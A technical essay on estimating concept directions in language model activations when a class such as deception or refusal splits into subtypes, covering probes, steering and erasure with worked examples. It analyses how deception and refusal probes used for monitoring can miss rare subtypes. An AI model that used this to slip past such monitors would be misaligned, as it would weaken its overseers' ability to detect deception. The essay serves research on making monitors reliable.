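# Estimating concept directions when the target class is multimodal

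## Activations, classes and the three uses of a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector that researchers use to represent a concept, such as truth, refusal or deception, inside a language model. They usually collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, run both groups through the model, and record its activations, the numbers it computes, at some point in its computation. They then average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector can be used to detect the concept, to push the model toward or away from it, or to remove its traces.

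The recipe treats everything that has the concept as one group with one typical member. Sometimes that is a fair description. But "deceptive" covers a bluff as well as a silence, and if the model represents these in different places, their average lies somewhere in between. Statisticians call a distribution with several separate peaks multimodal, and that is the sense of the word here: a class of examples that falls into several clusters. (The other common sense in AI, a model that handles images as well as text, has nothing to do with it.)

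### From text to one vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is typically several thousand numbers long. A list of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, so researchers speak of activation space and of directions in it.

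Most work on concept directions uses the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the token's input embedding (the vector the model looks up before any layer runs) plus the outputs of all the blocks up to the chosen layer. They take it at the last token of the text, at a layer slightly less than halfway through the model, for example layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

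Researchers choose the layer and token position in different ways. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and on the true statement that Toronto is. They copied activations one at a time from the second run into the first and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". One group of activations that affected the output was at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, and for LLaMA-2-13B they chose layer 15 at the full stop. For refusal, the natural position is just before the reply begins. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) read Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, at the last formatting token before the reply. Others compute a candidate vector at every layer and position and keep one, chosen by hand or by a numerical criterion, as *High-Dimensional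 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes.

The choice of which token to read can create clusters on its own. When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word of each statement instead of at the full stop, the largest variation in the data sometimes came from the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false.

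The two groups of texts form a contrast set, with a positive class that has the concept and a negative class that lacks it. Ideally they differ in nothing else. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, come close to this for deception by feeding the model the same reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Joad and colleagues use less closely matched texts, 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. Sometimes no matched negatives exist. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, wanted a direction for backtracking, which is dropping one line of reasoning and trying another, and used their whole dataset as the negative class. The overall mean is a weighted average of the two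 class means, so subtracting it from the positive mean gives a shorter vector in the same direction as subtracting the negative mean would, provided both averages run over the same kind of token.

Write μ1 for the mean activation of the positive class and μ0 for that of the negative class. The mean difference is

δ = μ1 − μ0.

With two positive examples at (5, 1) and (3, 3) and two negative ones at (1, 0) and (1, 2), the means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and δ is (3, 1). Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

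### Clouds, clusters and subtypes

The mean of a class gives its location, and the covariance matrix describes how the class spreads around it. The matrix contains the variance of each coordinate, which is its average squared distance from the mean, and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, which is the average product of their deviations. The covariance is positive when the two coordinates tend to rise together. The matrix can be used to calculate how widely the class spreads along any direction.

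A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its mean and covariance matrix. In two dimensions it looks like a round or oval cloud, densest at the mean. A mixture of Gaussians combines several such clouds. Drawing an example from the mixture means picking one cloud at random, with fixed probabilities, and then drawing a point from that cloud.

A subtype is a group within a class with its own mean activation. Suppose the positive class has K subtypes. Subtype k has mean m_k and makes up a share π_k of the class, and the shares add up to 1. Its subtype direction is d_k = m_k − μ0, where μ0 is the mean of the negative class, and δ is the average of the d_k weighted by the shares.

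In a two-dimensional example, the negative class is a round cloud at the origin, with variance 1 in every direction. The positive class is two clouds of the same size, centred at (4, 0) and (0, 4), each with half the positive examples. The mean of the positive class is (2, 2), but almost no examples lie near it because it is 2.8 standard deviations from the centre of either cloud. A single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the positive class is a long oval, with variance 9 along the line that joins the two clouds and 1 across it. Its density is highest at (2, 2), where it is about 18 times the density of the actual class.

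The number of subtypes in a class can differ from the number of peaks in its distribution. Two round clouds of equal size and weight merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the positive clouds were centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the class would still have two subtypes but only one peak. When the clouds have different shapes, there can even be more peaks than clouds. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, derive a function that gives the number of peaks for any two-component mixture. From here on, a "multimodal" class is one whose subtypes are well separated.

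### Reading, steering, erasing

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept from activations. Given a direction w and an activation h, it computes the score w·h (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. Probes are attractive because they add almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that helped Google DeepMind deploy probes against cyber-attack requests in its Gemini models.

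The common measure of a probe's success is AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three deceptive replies score 9, 8 and 2, and three honest ones score 4, 3 and 1, there are nine pairs to compare. The replies at 9 and 8 score above all three honest ones and the reply at 2 scores above only one, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A useless probe gets 0.5, and one that ranks the classes backwards gets less. A probe can have a respectable overall AUC and still do worse than chance on a subtype. In this example, if the reply at 2 represents a subtype of its own, the AUC for that subtype is 1/3.

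Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. The simplest version replaces the activation h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the strength. When Venhoff and colleagues added their backtracking vector, the models abandoned lines of reasoning more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A hard enough push along almost any direction changes something, so steering succeeds only if it produces the intended change without doing too much damage to the rest of the model's behaviour. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, so a reply that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. Sadeghi and Becker instead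 control for damage by comparing directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

Erasure means changing activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept from them. A simple method is projection, which replaces h with h − (h·r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length 1. This deletes the part of h that lies along r. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines erasure as successful when no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to train most probes. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the classes have equal means. Projecting out δ makes the two means equal, so it always meets this criterion.

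Erasure can succeed and still leave much of the information about the class in the activations. In the two-cloud example above, projecting out δ moves the positive subtypes to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), on either side of the negatives, so the class means coincide. A rule that flags every point more than 1.4 units from the centre still finds about 92% of the positives, though it also flags 16% of the negatives. The rule isn't linear, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but a neural network could compute something like it.

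The same vector need not be best for probing, steering and erasure. Suppose a concept raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe. It is a worse steering vector because it also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. It is also poor for erasure, because projecting it out leaves a difference of (½, ½) between the class means. The mean difference, (1, 0), is a poor probe when the noise is large, but adding it moves activations exactly as the concept does, and projecting it out leaves only noise.

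Experiments on real models also show that directions can classify about equally well but differ in how well they steer. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models. Trained linear probes and mean differences detected the concepts equally well, with average AUCs of 0.940 and 0.942, but the probes scored 0.098 for steering and the mean differences 0.239. Both steering scores are low on a scale that runs to 2, and plain prompting scored 0.894. Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is in a true statement. A logistic-regression probe trained on statements about cities scored 0.13 and the mean difference from the same data scored 0.77, although the two classified about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap depends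 a lot on the model.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the mean difference and a version corrected for spread. In three models, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The best direction for detection therefore tends to steer less well than the mean difference, but not always, so showing that a direction works for one use requires testing it on that use.

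### Kinds of deception, kinds of refusal

Safety concepts probably have subtypes, because the everyday words for them cover many different behaviors. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure, and the AUC of a single generic probe ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across their test sets. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission, and instructed lies from unprompted ones. Fabrication and omission can each be instructed or unprompted, so the number of subtypes depends on which differences one counts.

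Refusal is just as broad. A model may decline to help with a crime, to book a flight because it has no means of doing so, or to correct an essay that the user forgot to attach. Joad and colleagues count all of these as non-compliance, along with declining to answer questions that presuppose a human body and wrongly refusing harmless requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cites a lack of ability, the developer's policy, ethics, or no reason.

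None of this proves that the activations form clusters. People can name 16 kinds of lie even if a model doesn't represent them in 16 separate regions. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that the clusters are real, and plot activations from two models, coloured by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The colouring is weak evidence, since k-means divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests. Harmful instructions in the same group also resemble one another in content, which is stronger evidence, though the resemblance may reflect the topic of a request more than the way the model refuses it. *One Vector or Many?* (2026), which tests steering methods built on the clustering assumption, leaves open whether toxic text occupies distinct regions.

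Still, the possibility that a class consists of subtypes, with means m_k and shares π_k, matters to anyone who computes δ from varied examples. Summarising such a class with one mean may well have different effects on a detector, a steering vector and an eraser.

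## What the mean difference measures when a class has subtypes

When a class has subtypes, δ is the average of the subtype directions weighted by their shares, because μ1 = Σ π_k m_k and the shares add up to 1:

δ = μ1 − μ0 = Σ π_k (m_k − μ0) = Σ π_k d_k.

The mean difference δ weights the directions d_k, which depend on the model, by the shares π_k, which depend on whoever assembled the dataset. Suppose two teams study the same model and the same class, which has two subtypes with directions (6, 0) and (0, 6). A team whose positive examples are 90% the first subtype gets δ = (5.4, 0.6), and a team with the opposite mix gets (0.6, 5.4). Both teams did the arithmetic correctly and would give their vectors the same name, but the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.22 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

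The shares also depend on what is averaged. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens in all replies, so a subtype with longer replies counts for more. If two subtypes have the same number of examples but one has replies three times as long, the shares are 75% and 25%. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead computes a vector for each question and weights all questions equally.

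The size of a subtype's contribution to δ is its share of the class times the length of its direction, so a rare subtype with a long direction can still dominate. One subtype seems to dominate a vector that Hiramatsu and colleagues computed by subtracting the mean activation of safe replies from that of very unsafe ones. To find its components, they paired each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network rebuilds each input from a few learned directions, 16 in this case. Some of the directions corresponded to hacking, explosives, human trafficking and propaganda. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, however, the pooled "unsafe" vector narrowly represented cyberattacks. Either a large share of hacking examples or an unusually long hacking direction would produce this.

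### Orthogonal, rare and opposed subtypes

How much the averaging hurts a probe depends on the angles between the subtype directions and on the shares. In the cases below, the negative class and every subtype are round Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in all directions, and every d_k has length 6. The means are known exactly, so none of the errors come from having too little data. Define the separation of subtype k as the distance between its mean score and the negatives' mean score, in standard deviations:

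s_k = δ·d_k / |δ|.

A random subtype member's score minus a random negative's score has mean s_k and variance 2. The AUC for the subtype is therefore Φ(s_k/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A probe that used d_k would have a separation of 6 and an AUC above 0.9999.

If K subtypes have equal shares and their vectors d_k are orthogonal with length 6, the sum of the d_k has length 6√K by Pythagoras. Their mean, δ, therefore has length 6/√K. Each d_k also has a component of length 6/√K along δ, so all the subtypes have the same separation and the AUC is Φ(6/√(2K)).

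| Number of subtypes | Separation | AUC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | above 0.9999 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 36 | 1 | 0.760 | 9% |

The share of positives detected, shown in the last column, falls much faster than the AUC, and it matters more for monitoring a model when the concept is rare. Even a probe with an AUC of 0.983 misses a quarter of the positives at a 1% false positive rate.

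Unequal shares do more damage than equal ones, and the damage is harder to notice. If the two orthogonal subtypes from the start of the section have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, then δ = (5.4, 0.6). The common subtype has a separation of 5.96 and an AUC of nearly 1, while the rare one has a separation of 0.66 and an AUC of 0.68. The overall AUC is the share-weighted average of the two AUCs, 0.97. At 1% false alarms, the probe catches almost all of the common subtype but only about 5% of the rare one. The activations contain the information needed to do better, and even the Fisher direction, which is also a single vector, recovers most of the loss.

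If the rare subtype's share drops to 1%, its AUC falls to 0.52, which is close to guessing, while the overall AUC rises to 0.995 because the rare subtype makes up fewer of the positives. In this example, someone who knows the subtypes can bring both AUCs to 0.999 by giving the subtypes equal weight.

Medical imaging has a well-documented case of the same pattern. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. In 80% of the positive test images the patient already had a chest drain, which is the usual treatment, and for these the AUC was 0.94. For patients without a drain, whose condition was untreated and potentially fatal, it was 0.77. (The weighted average of the two would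 be 0.91, so the overall figure must rest on somewhat different images or labels.)

A rare subtype can still be easy to detect. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images showing hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal class, but the classifier's AUC was 0.98 on them, compared with 0.91 overall. Hardware is easy to see on an X-ray, so a subtype like this probably has a long d_k.

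The problem also arises in classifiers that don't use mean differences, such as these networks. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proves a related result for linear classifiers trained with regularised logistic loss. On some distributions, their accuracy on the worst subclass shrinks in proportion to the rare subclasses' share, down to zero. Minimising the loss on the subclass where it is highest, instead of the average loss, brings that accuracy close to 1 on the same distributions but requires subclass labels.

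The worst arrangement is two opposed subtypes, at d and −d. If they have equal shares, δ is zero and gives no direction. Along any direction w, one subtype scores as far above the negatives as the other scores below them, so the two AUCs add up to 1 and the overall AUC is exactly 0.5. A linear rule can still catch one subtype by using direction d and a high threshold, but it misses the other. A nonlinear rule that flags scores far from zero on either side would catch both.

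With unequal shares, δ points toward the common subtype and ranks the rare one below the negatives. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case, with a share p of the target class in the common subtype and equally many examples in each class. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the mean difference as its direction in this setting, has an error rate of at least about (1 − p)/2 however far apart the clusters are. At p = 0.9, this is 5% of all examples, which is the entire rare subtype. The paper's motivating example is a negative film review that praises the film until the last few words.

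Cancellation can also be hard to notice, because a short δ can be mistaken for a sign of a weak concept. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates muon pairs like those in particle-collision data, makes the general point that individual pairs of examples can show large responses that cancel in the mean.

In language models, the subtypes of a class can have nearly opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark plotted true and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, the step from false to true pointed in opposite directions for the two forms. The same happened with affirmative and negated statements in the model's early layers. In LLaMA-2-70B, the "larger" and "smaller" forms shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark then compared a mean difference from "larger" statements alone with one from both forms. Adding the second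 form lowered the vector's score for making the model treat false statements as true from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, but only from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70B model.

Marks and Tegmark describe the drop as surprising and don't explain it. Partial cancellation could explain it, because they scaled each vector to the distance between the two class means, and averaging opposed differences shrinks that distance. But training on both forms also made the probes more accurate on other kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark suggest that pooling reduces the influence of features that correlate with truth in one form and falsehood in the other. Averaging can therefore produce a better direction than either form alone when it cancels unwanted features.

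### When the classes come from different contexts

In the "larger" and "smaller" data, both classes contain both forms of statement. Positives and negatives usually both come from a range of contexts, meaning topics, formats and speakers. If a context is more common in one class than in the other, δ reflects the context as well as the concept.

Let π_c⁺ be the share of context c among the positives and π_c⁻ its share among the negatives, and let m_c⁺ and m_c⁻ be the mean activations of the positives and negatives in that context. Then

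δ = Σ π_c⁺ m_c⁺ − Σ π_c⁻ m_c⁻.

For any four numbers, ab − a′b′ equals ½(a + a′)(b − b′) + ½(a − a′)(b + b′), as multiplying out confirms. Applying this to each context, with the shares as a and a′ and the means as b and b′, gives

δ = Σ π̄_c δ_c + Σ (π_c⁺ − π_c⁻) m̄_c.

Here δ_c = m_c⁺ − m_c⁻ is the mean difference within context c, and a bar marks the unweighted average of the positive and negative values. The sum with δ_c is the within-context term, which compares positive and negative examples from the same context. The other sum, the composition term, depends on where the contexts lie in activation space and how much their proportions differ between the classes. It can be large even if the concept has no effect on the activations.

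The composition term can outweigh the concept's effect and reverse the sign of the mean difference. Suppose deception raises one coordinate by 1 in every context, but the coordinate is also 4 higher in conversations about money than in small talk. If the deceptive examples are mostly small talk and the honest ones are mostly about money, the mean difference on that coordinate can be negative.

| | Small talk | Money | Class mean |
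|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive: coordinate (share) | 1 (80%) | 5 (20%) | 1.8 |
| Honest: coordinate (share) | 0 (20%) | 4 (80%) | 3.2 |

The mean difference is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, which is the sum of a within-context term, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and a composition term, 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 4.5 = −2.4. In both contexts, a probe built on this vector would score honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones, and adding the vector would move the model toward honesty on this coordinate. The probe would still do better than chance on a test set with the same skew, so an ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

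Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, treatment A succeeded more often than B with small stones (93% against 87%) and with large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Doctors gave A to more of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. With stone size as the context, the formula gives a within-context term of +5.37 percentage points in A's favour and a composition term of −9.94, for a total of −4.57.

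The formula comes from demography. Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to split the difference between two populations' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to different rates among people of the same age, race and sex and a part due to the populations' different make-up (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). In 1973, Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately arrived at a regression version for wage gaps, without knowing of Kitagawa's paper. The methods are jointly called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, but Oaxaca and Sierminska show that they coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is ordinary linear regression. The algebra above doesn't need a yes-or-no outcome and works for each coordinate of an activation.

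The split is partly a matter of convention. For example, weighting the within-context differences by the positive class's shares is as legitimate as weighting them by the average shares, but it gives a different split when δ_c varies across contexts. In the deception example, δ_c is 1 in both contexts, so every choice of weights gives the same split.

Researchers have found that the examples used to compute a steering vector can be unbalanced in many ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where an age direction computed mostly from old men mixes gender with age.

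Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their mean-based vector was the mean of the target concept minus the average of all the concept means. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score (out of 2) fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

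When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to project the topic direction out of the skewed vector, the score rose to 0.583. This shows that the skewed vector still contained the concept, and that its lower score was not simply due to a lack of useful examples. Their own method, which needs no topic labels, keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It scored 0.543.

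### What matched pairs remove

Matched pairs remove the composition term. If every positive example has a negative partner in the same context, then π_c⁺ = π_c⁻ for every context, so the composition term is zero. In the deception example, pairing each deceptive reply with an honest one from the same kind of conversation gives honest examples that are 80% small talk and 20% money. Their mean is 0.8, so δ = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which is the correct value.

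The benefit of pairing comes entirely from the choice of examples. The average difference within pairs always equals the difference between the class means, so changing which examples are paired in a balanced dataset leaves δ unchanged. Giving each context the same total weight in both classes therefore has the same effect as exact pairing, provided the contexts are labelled and each contains examples of both classes.

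That last condition can fail. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the models succeeded almost exactly when they answered "contradiction" and failed when they answered "entailment". A vector that contrasts successes with failures therefore contrasts the two labels, even if researchers meant it to capture reasoning. With so little overlap, there are almost no examples that reweighting could use, and only different data would help.

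The strictest pairs differ in one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects per concept in sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Taking the difference within a pair removes only what the two sentences share, such as the chef. The last word always differs, so δ contains whatever the model computes about the words "happy" and "sad" as well as what it computes about emotion. More pairs from the same template wouldn't separate the two.

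Even with perfect pairs, the mean difference is an average over contexts, Σ π_c δ_c, and if the δ_c disagree, the same problems arise as with subtypes. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this disagreement for 20 concepts. For each concept, they used 5 pairs of contrasting prompts on each of 100 questions and computed the average cosine similarity among the 500 resulting differences. They then separated comparisons within a question from comparisons between questions. Low similarity within a question means that the prompts are inconsistent, which better prompts can fix. High similarity within questions but low similarity between them means that the direction itself changes with context.

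If there are many differences and each has length 1, their mean has length √A, where A is their average cosine similarity. With K orthogonal subtypes in equal shares, two random differences belong to the same subtype with probability 1/K. Without noise, A is therefore 1/K and the mean has length 1/√K, so it shrinks by the same factor of √K as in the table.

Robertson and colleagues found that concepts whose directions vary more between questions had lower best steering scores (correlation −0.46) and took more trials to tune. They call the averaged vector a poor compromise for such concepts. But they also argue that a useful single vector often exists, and that much of the apparent failure comes from stopping the search over layers and strengths too soon. The correlation is moderate enough to be consistent with both claims.

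*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports sharper disagreement between contexts. The direction that most promotes a concept in one context achieves, in another, only 10 to 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction. A direction optimised for a single context is bound to do less well in others, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly an average over many contexts would do.

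### When the mean difference serves every subtype

For a probe, δ serves subtype k if it meets two conditions: δ·d_k must be positive, and the separation it produces must be large enough for the task. Writing out the inner product shows what the sign depends on:

δ·d_k = π_k |d_k|² + Σ_{j≠k} π_j d_j·d_k.

Subtype k's own contribution to δ·d_k is always positive. The other subtypes increase δ·d_k if their directions make an acute angle with d_k and reduce it if the angle is obtuse. If no two subtype directions make an obtuse angle, the sign condition holds for every subtype, whatever the shares. The average of δ·d_k over the subtypes, weighted by their shares, is |δ|², so at least one subtype satisfies the condition unless δ is zero.

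The mean difference δ can point away from a rare subtype even when that subtype's direction is only slightly more than 90 degrees from the common one's. Suppose the two directions have equal length and the rare subtype makes up 10% of the class. Then δ·d_k is negative for the rare subtype when the cosine similarity of the two directions is below −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of just over 96 degrees. In that case, a probe along δ ranks the rare subtype worse than chance.

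A positive sign only guarantees that the subtype's mean score is above the negatives' mean. How far above it needs to be depends on the noise. If the subtype and the negatives are Gaussian with covariances Σ_k and Σ_0, the exact AUC is

AUC_k = Φ( δ·d_k / √(δᵀΣ_kδ + δᵀΣ_0δ) ),

where δᵀΣδ is the variance of the scores w·h when w = δ. With unit noise this reduces to Φ(s_k/√2), as before. An AUC of 0.95 then requires a separation of 2.3, and catching 90% of a subtype at 1% false alarms requires 3.6. In the example with lengths of 6 and a share of 0.1, the rare subtype reaches an AUC of 0.95 only if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.29 with the common one. If the two are orthogonal, it needs a share of about 30%.

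The same inner product matters for steering, because adding a small positive multiple of δ to the negative mean brings it closer to the mean of subtype k if and only if δ·d_k is positive. How close it can get depends on the angle between δ and d_k. In the running example, the negative mean is 6 units from the rare subtype's mean, and no multiple of δ brings it nearer than 5.96. A model may still respond to steering along δ even if its activations don't end up near any positive example.

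There is some evidence that separation along δ matters for steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along δ, and for those whose individual activation differences pointed in more similar directions. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well overall. Changing the dataset can therefore noticeably change the direction of δ without making it steer worse.

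## The worst-case guarantee for the mean difference and its premises

Nora Belrose argues on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, that someone who doesn't know how a model reads a concept, and assumes only that the reading is related to their own labels, can't find a steering vector with a better worst case than δ. This is a reason to use δ even though it can look arbitrary because it changes with the mix of examples. The argument has three premises, none of which concerns the shape of the classes.

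### The premises

Suppose that some later part of the model computes its own version of the concept from the activation x. This version may differ from the researcher's because the labels contain human misconceptions or because the model uses a different concept that correlates with the labelled one. The first premise is that the model's version is a linear score, η(x) = β·x + α, where the researcher doesn't know β or α. We call such a predictor a reader.

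The second premise is that the reader beats every constant guess on the researcher's labels. Belrose calls such a reader admissible. With classes of equal size and cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69, so an admissible reader's average loss must be below that.

The third premise is that the loss is convex and monotonic. A loss is convex if its value at an average of several scores is never more than the average of the losses at those scores. It is monotonic if raising the score never increases the loss on a positive example and never reduces it on a negative one. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss used in support vector machines meet both conditions.

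### The proof

The first theorem is that every admissible reader has β·δ > 0. Because the reader is linear, β·δ equals its mean score on the positives minus its mean score on the negatives, so every admissible reader scores the positives higher on average.

1. Replace each example's score with the mean score of its class. By convexity, the average loss can't rise.
2. Replace both class means with the overall mean score. The positives' mean was at or below the overall mean and the negatives' was at or above it, so positive scores rise or stay put and negative scores fall or stay put. By monotonicity, the loss again can't rise.
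3. Every example now has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the reader, so the reader wasn't admissible.

The proof depends on the distributions only through their class means, so it holds whether the positives form one cluster or twenty. If the subtypes cancel exactly and δ is zero, the theorem is still true, but no readers are admissible, so it applies to none.

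The converse also holds, at least for cross-entropy. Any β with β·δ > 0 becomes admissible with a suitable offset and positive scale. If we add c(β·x) to the best constant guess and increase c from zero, the loss initially falls at the rate p(1 − p) β·δ, where p is the share of positives.

Steering a distance a along a unit vector u changes the reader's score by a(u·β). The vector β has a component along δ, which must point the same way as δ, and a perpendicular component, which could be anything. If u points along δ, the perpendicular component has no effect and the score always rises. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some admissible reader has a perpendicular component that opposes u strongly enough to lower its score. So δ is the only direction that raises the score of every admissible reader.

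In the running example, where δ = (5.4, 0.6), steering along (1, 1), which weights the two subtypes equally, can lower an admissible reader's score. The reader β = (1, −2) has an inner product of 4.2 with δ, so some rescaled version of it is admissible. A step of length 1 along (1, 1) lowers the score of β by 0.71, while a step of the same length along δ raises it by 0.77.

Whether to guard against such a reader depends on what the rare 10% of positives are. If they are labelling errors, the model may well score them below the negatives, and δ is the safer choice. If they are a real subtype, a reader that counts them against the concept is unlikely. When only the readers (1, 0) and (0, 1) are considered, one for each subtype, equal weights do better because they raise the smaller of the two gains from 0.11 to 0.71. The case for δ is strongest when nobody can tell whether the rare positives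 are a subtype or label noise.

### A positive effect of any size

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but puts no lower limit on its size. An admissible reader can be almost perpendicular to δ, and steering along δ then barely changes its score. In the running example, a unit step along δ raises the score of the common subtype's reader by 0.99 and that of the rare subtype's reader by 0.11. Raising the rare reader's score by 6, the distance from the negatives to the rare subtype, requires a step of 10δ. That moves the negative mean to (54, 6), nine times as far along the first axis as the common subtype's mean. Steering that hard would probably ruin the output before it produced the rare behaviour.

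A higher score also doesn't necessarily change what the model does. Steering is less reliable when classes overlap, and Braun's explanation is that an activation's position along δ then predicts less well how the model interprets it. Overlapping classes still satisfy Belrose's premises as long as their means differ.

The second premise is close to the conclusion. In the running example, the best detector of the rare subtype has the score 6x₂ − 18, in log-odds. It isn't admissible on the pooled labels, because it assigns almost no probability to the common positives and its average loss is about 8.1. Shrinking and shifting the score makes it admissible, and neither operation changes the sign of the steering effect. That sign depends only on whether the detector scores positives above negatives on average. If it does, adding δ raises its score. This result is simpler than "worst-case optimal"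 might suggest, but it is still useful because it shows exactly which condition must fail for δ to push the wrong way.

It also makes the guarantee depend on the dataset. Each team's mean difference is the best worst-case choice for that team's labels. A team with the opposite mix of subtypes has a mean difference of (0.6, 5.4). The reader (1, −2) has an inner product of −10.2 with that vector, so no rescaling can make it admissible for that team.

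### Readers that the guarantee leaves out

A reader for a subtype opposed to δ fails the second premise. If the common subtype is at (6, 0) and the rare one is at (−6, 0), with the same shares, then δ = (4.8, 0). A reader for the rare subtype, with β = (−1, 0), gives the positives a mean score of −4.8 and the negatives 0, and adding δ lowers its score. Something like this occurs in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest, and it ranked ordinary true and false statements mostly backwards, with an AUC of about 0.28.

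Unbalanced contexts can have the same result. In the earlier example of deception in small talk and conversations about money, a reader that correctly tracks deception within each context still gives the deceptive examples a lower average score than the honest ones. Belrose's argument allows for imperfect labels, but not for a confound strong enough to reverse the means.

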